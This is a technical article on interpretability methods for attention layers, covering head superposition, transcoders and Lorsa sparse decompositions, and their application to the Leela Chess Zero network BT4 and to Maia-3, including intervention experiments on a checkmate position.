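In Maia-3, removing one attention head weakened knight forks and strengthened aimless knight moves. The result may be mixed because a head is the wrong unit to study. If a head does several jobs, its attention map blends them and, as Kadem and Zheng point out, removing it disrupts them all. If several heads share a job, none of them will look responsible for it. Researchers have therefore begun to approximate attention layers with thousands of much smaller units, each ideally doing one job.

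### One head, several jobs

In the language model Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, one early head attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from a line break to the previous one. It also attends from 776 to 1 in the year 1776, which the model reads as those two tokens. Earlier work had studied the head only for line breaks. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each job.

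But a head that is active in many situations may still do only one job. Another head in this model helps answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and continue dialogues. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head finds the relevant content and copies it in all three cases.

Packing several features or jobs into the same units is called *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the standard source for the idea that a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions by letting the features overlap. Attention heads may share jobs in the same way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a small experiment in which a model with only two heads had to reproduce five artificial attention jobs. The model spread the jobs over both heads, as long as each job involved only a few of the numbers in a token's vector.

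*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes another toy model, in which two heads each attend almost entirely to one source token and rank the possible sources in opposite orders. When two important tokens are present, each head attends to a different one. In a game, both attention maps would look like selection, as with the two heads that subtracted player y from ball y.

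### Dictionaries for feed-forward layers and for attention

A *sparse dictionary* describes a network's internal vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a long list of directions. The vector for a chess square might be 3.1 times "enemy knight here" plus 1.4 times "own bishop can reach this square". The entries are usually called features, and the multipliers are their activations. The list can have many more features than the vector has numbers, because only a few are active at once.

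A *transcoder* does this for a feed-forward layer. It takes the layer's input x and learns to predict its output y:

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Top-K keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each feature therefore has a condition, which is a row of W_E, and an effect, which is a column of W_D.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, extend the approach to attention. Their method, Lorsa, trains thousands of tiny heads to reproduce the output of one attention layer. For receiving token i and source tokens j, a tiny head computes

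A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_V · x_j)

output_i = z_i w_O

A tiny head reads one number, w_V · x_j, from each source token and writes in one direction, w_O, whereas an ordinary head passes on a whole vector from each source. At each token, only the K tiny heads with the largest z contribute to the output. The terms that sum to z, A_ij (w_V · x_j), form the *z-pattern*, which gives each source token's contribution. The z-pattern is more informative than an attention map because it includes the value as well as the attention weight.

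He et al. traced the tiny heads of Pythia-160M, a small language model, back to the original heads. About half came mainly from a single head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. Many jobs in this model therefore seem to have their own head, while many others are spread across several.

The tiny heads don't always correspond to concepts a person would choose. When the language model Llama-3.1-8B computes 36 + 62, three tiny heads carry the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so three features together represent the value of a single variable.

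### Where two variables meet

In Lorsa's formula, variables can combine in the match between query and key and in the sum over sources. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, write the match in terms of features:

score(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) m_ab

Here f_a(i) is the activation of feature a on the receiving token, f_b(j) is the activation of feature b on the source token, and m_ab is a fixed number that depends on the head's weights. Each term is a product that is zero unless both features are present, so it can form a conjunction between the receiving square and the source square.

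Take an invented chess feature that should be active on the enemy queen's square if the player's own queen is on the board. The score is 4 if the receiving square has the enemy queen and the source has the player's own, and 0 for all other pairs of the 64 squares. The tiny head reads a value of 1 from its own queen and 0 from everything else. Its activation is then:

| Receiving square | Own queen on the board | No own queen |
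|---|---|---|
| Enemy queen | 0.464 | 0 |
| Empty | 0.016 | 0 |

The double difference is 0.448, nearly the whole activation, so this single unit computes a conjunction. But it sums over sources, so if two bishops bear on the same square, their contributions add up, apart from their competition for attention weight. A Lorsa feature can therefore be both a conjunction of a square with each source and a mixture of the sources.

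The query-key match is also the part that Lorsa splits least. He et al. found that accuracy fell sharply if the tiny heads' queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, so they kept the full size and saved parameters by having groups of tiny heads share one query-key match. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 tiny heads per layer share 96 matches, so the 64 heads in each group have the same attention map and differ only in what they read and write. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting the query-key space itself into a few readable components.

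Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes another design, the multitoken transcoder, in which each feature has its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention maps. This suits jobs that several heads share, but the design uses those maps without explaining them.

### The units in a chess network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers of 32 heads. Unlike Maia-3, BT4 learned through reinforcement learning on self-play games. Each attention and feed-forward layer has 16,384 features, 30 of which are active on each square. The features were trained on 800 million squares, or 12.5 million positions, from Lichess games.

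To check their labels, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of a selection of features and compared it with the feature's activity. Precision is the share of active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. Some of the results, sorted by what the features combine, are:

| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
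| **Single variable** | | |
| Enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| **Relation between two pieces, or a piece and a square** | | |
| Enemy queen, with input from own queen | 98.5% | 100% |
| Square a bishop's move from own bishop (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square a knight's move from own knight | 100% | 61.3% |
| Enemy piece that own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Queen exchange | 74.6% | 49.5% |
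| **Tactic with several pieces** | | |
| Square near enemy king where own queen can give check | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| Square where enemy rook or queen may soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Own rook or queen lost after a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Square where own queen or rook can give checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |

The two-queen feature looks like the invented one above. Precision alone could be misleading because players often trade queens, so the board usually has both queens or neither. A feature that marked every enemy queen would therefore satisfy a two-queen rule most of the time. Deleting the player's own queen and checking whether the feature switches off would show whether it depends on both queens.

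Low recall may mean that the dictionary divides a concept among several narrower features, which is called *feature splitting*, or that the feature depends on something the rule leaves out. For the check-threat feature, the rule holds 98.3% of the time when the feature is active, but the feature is inactive on 60% of the squares that satisfy the rule. Some further condition, not yet identified, must separate those squares from the 40% where the feature is active. If that condition is a game variable, the feature combines more variables than its label suggests.

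A label can also describe a more specific concept than its rule tests. Lin and colleagues describe the last feature in the table as marking checkmate, but its rule only requires a check, so the 64.5% precision applies to check, the easier concept.

Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 without knowing their type:

| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
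| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single neurons in feed-forward layers | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players found the new units much more consistent than neurons. They rated the Lorsa features without seeing the z-patterns, which would probably have helped them. They didn't rate ordinary attention heads, so the scores are no evidence that Lorsa features are easier to understand than the heads they replace.

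### A checkmate on h7

The paper's main example is a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. But BT4 gives the checkmate a probability of 28.75%, slightly below the 35.8% it gives to capturing the knight with a pawn.

The mate is a conjunction by the rules of chess. The queen has to reach h7, the bishop has to protect it, and the rook must not defend the square. Lin and colleagues tested whether features for these conditions affect the move:

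| Intervention | Probability of the mate | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75% | |
| Cut attention from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.35% | −0.28 |
| Steer the three bishop features with a factor of −2 | 0.7% | −4.05 |
| Copy the rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7 | 9.32% | −1.37 |
| Remove the own-pawn feature on g2 | 90.6% | +3.17 |

The three bishop features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, mark squares that the bishop could reach. Cutting the link from d3 sharply reduced their activation on h7, so they combine information from the two squares. The bishop's signal makes a fairly small contribution to the move. Testing for a conjunction would require repeating the experiment with the queen elsewhere to see whether the bishop's signal then matters less.

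The drop to 0.7% is harder to interpret. *Steering* adds a multiple of a feature's current output to the network's vector:

new vector = old vector + α × activation × direction

Setting α = −1 removes the feature. Setting α = −2 also adds its opposite, which may create a vector that no real position produces. Lin and colleagues chose the stronger factor because they think that similar features in other layers act as backups. The three features do have similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, against 0.17 for random pairs, so subtracting one also counteracts the others. But the collapse could also be damage from an unnatural input. An equally large push in unrelated directions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

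The rook-coverage feature is active on g7, where the rook protects the knight. Copying it to h7 should make the network treat the pawn there as defended, and the mate did become much less likely. But the rule for this feature also includes an enemy knight. If the feature marks only defended knights, it would be inactive on the h7 pawn even if the rook defended it, and the copy would create a combination that doesn't occur in real positions.

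This step comes closest to a conjunction because of its side effects. A layer-1 feature for queen checks supported along a diagonal fell to zero on h7, although the queen and bishop hadn't moved. A feature for a knight that blocks a rook's protection also fell to zero there. The rook's coverage therefore seems to switch off features that depend on other pieces. However, Top-K sets a feature to zero whenever 30 others exceed it. This cutoff comes from the dictionary, not from BT4's attention, so a gradual decline in the network could look like a switch.

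Lin and colleagues report each intervention separately, but cutting the bishop link and copying the rook feature together would be a better test. If the bishop and the rook contribute separately to the log odds, the combined intervention should lower the probability of mate to about 7.2%. If the bishop's support has no effect once the rook defends h7, the probability should stay near 9.3%. The two predictions are close because cutting the bishop link has such a small effect, so it would take many positions to tell them apart.

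They also find that a feature's effect on the move is nearly proportional to the steering factor, with an average correlation of 0.96 over 100 positions. A conjunction such as the product xy is also proportional to x when y is held fixed, so this result is not evidence for plain addition.

### The pawn on g2

The largest effect in the table comes from a feature that detects a single variable, the pawn on g2. Removing the pawn from the board raises the probability of the mate to 91.7%, and removing the feature raises it to almost the same value. This is good evidence that the network represents the pawn with this feature.

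Removing the pawn raises the logit for the mate by 1.55 and lowers those for the two rival moves by 4.55 and 3.37. Much of the mate's gain over the rival moves therefore comes from the drop in their logits. A single variable can change the choice of move in this way even if no feature relates the pawn to the mate.

Removing the pawn feature raised the probability of the mate by about 62 percentage points, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the pawn protecting the queen on h3. Without the pawn feature, a queen-exchange feature on h3 fell by 37%, which they interpret as the network treating the queen as unprotected and favoring a queen move. But steering the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of the mate by only 3.62 points. It also made the rival queen move on d7 more likely, whereas removing the pawn feature nearly eliminated that move. The proposed explanation can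 therefore account for only a small part of the effect.

### Do features for the same move work together?

In a second analysis, covering many positions, Lin and colleagues took the 100 features with the most influence on the probability of each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared 7% of their combined features, compared with 0.17% for random sets. When the network was confident, the overlap was 1.6%.

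In these confident positions, removing one feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67%, and those for the other move by 1.8%. Features for the same move evidently depend on one another. Some of this dependence comes from how the researchers chose the features, because a feature that influences a move usually does so through later features that also influence it. The researchers also removed only one feature at a time, so the results can't distinguish a chain of simple contributions from a set of features that must all be present.

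### Relations in Maia-3's feed-forward layers

Many features in Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 transcoder also represent relations between pieces. The order of the features is arbitrary, so the ones they annotated are close to a random sample and usefully complement Lin and colleagues' selected examples. Of the 38 features with a description, six are labeled "not interpretable" and a seventh is only partly interpretable.

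Some of the others concern one piece, such as an enemy knight at the side of the board, but many concern two or more. One marks a square that pawns of both colours control, and another marks an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. The most complex marks an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends. A few mark either of two apparently unrelated things, such as a rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn, so the splitting is incomplete.

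Monroe and colleagues based these descriptions on the positions where each feature is most active, which can't distinguish a conjunction from a sum. Suppose the knight feature adds 2 for an attack by a bishop and 2 for a defence by a bishop. Its strongest activations, at 4, will all be on knights that are both attacked and defended, so the natural label will include both properties. But the feature would also be active at half strength on knights with only one of them, which the full range of activations would show.

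### Rules, including rules about absence

Friedman and colleagues replace such labels with explicit rules that they derive from a head's weights. They studied GPT-2 small, an older language model. In a typical rule, an output feature becomes active when the current word is "then" and "If" occurs earlier in the text. In the formula above, "then" is a feature of the receiving token, "If" is a feature of the source token, and their product raises the attention score. This rule has the same form as "enemy queen, with input from own queen" in the chess network.

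Around 100 of these pair rules together described most features well, though the rules worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 strongest activations with 100 cases where the feature was inactive, and left out weak activations.

Some rules depend on a word being absent. One feature responds to the end of a web address, but less so if the word "twitter" occurs earlier. That word draws attention away from the token that would activate the feature, and its own value lowers the feature's activation. Most of the features with a pair rule had a potential distractor of this kind. When the researchers added distracting words to real examples, activation fell further with each copy.

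An absence rule is a conjunction, because the effect of one token depends on whether another is present. Looking at the strongest examples would almost never reveal such a rule, since the distractor is missing from all of them. Chess has many such conditions, such as a check that works only if nothing can block it. The low recall of some of Leela's tactical features may be partly due to absence conditions that the hand-written rules omit. Deriving rules from the weights of Leela's Lorsa features could test this.

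Friedman and colleagues also found counting features, including one that becomes more active the more often the word "games" has appeared. Its activation comes from the sum over source tokens, so no single pair of tokens explains it.

### Does the method find its units or create them?

Lin and colleagues studied a single network, BT4, and picked the detailed cases themselves. They concentrate on moves with probabilities above 25%, where the pathways are less noisy. In one further case, a mate that begins with a knight sacrifice on g6, information passes back to g6 from features on the square the rook later occupies. This agrees with the earlier work on look-ahead heads. In another, BT4 finds a difficult sacrifice, but the pathway doesn't explicitly represent how the knights cooperate, which is part of why the move works.

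The dictionaries also leave out some of what the network computes. They explain more than 60% of the variance in every layer, so up to 40% could be missing in the worst layers. An analysis based on the dictionaries would miss any compound feature in that remainder.

The greater danger in studying compound features is that a dictionary can create compounds of its own. Suppose a network adds vector a to a square when a knight there would attack the king, and vector b when it would attack the queen. For a fork, it adds both. A dictionary with entries for a and b needs two active features to describe a fork, but one with an extra entry for a + b needs only one. Since each square has a limited number of active features, training can favour the extra entry. That entry would then identify forks with perfect precision and recall, even though the network had only added two separate vectors.

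Anthropic ran into a similar problem in small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The dictionary features looked sensible and often corresponded to different ways of drawing a digit, but the researchers found no clear evidence that they were the network's "true features" rather than clusters of similar images.

Lorsa can also make a single relation look like several separate, simple features. Each Lorsa feature can write in only one direction, so the dictionary has to break up any relation that the network represents in several dimensions.

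The original network's vectors provide a check that doesn't depend on the dictionary. For the fork, one could apply the earlier four-board test to the landing square's vector instead of the move's logit. If the dictionary has a fork feature but the double difference is close to zero, the compound comes from the dictionary. If the double difference is large and points in the direction that the fork feature writes, the network itself has combined the two threats.
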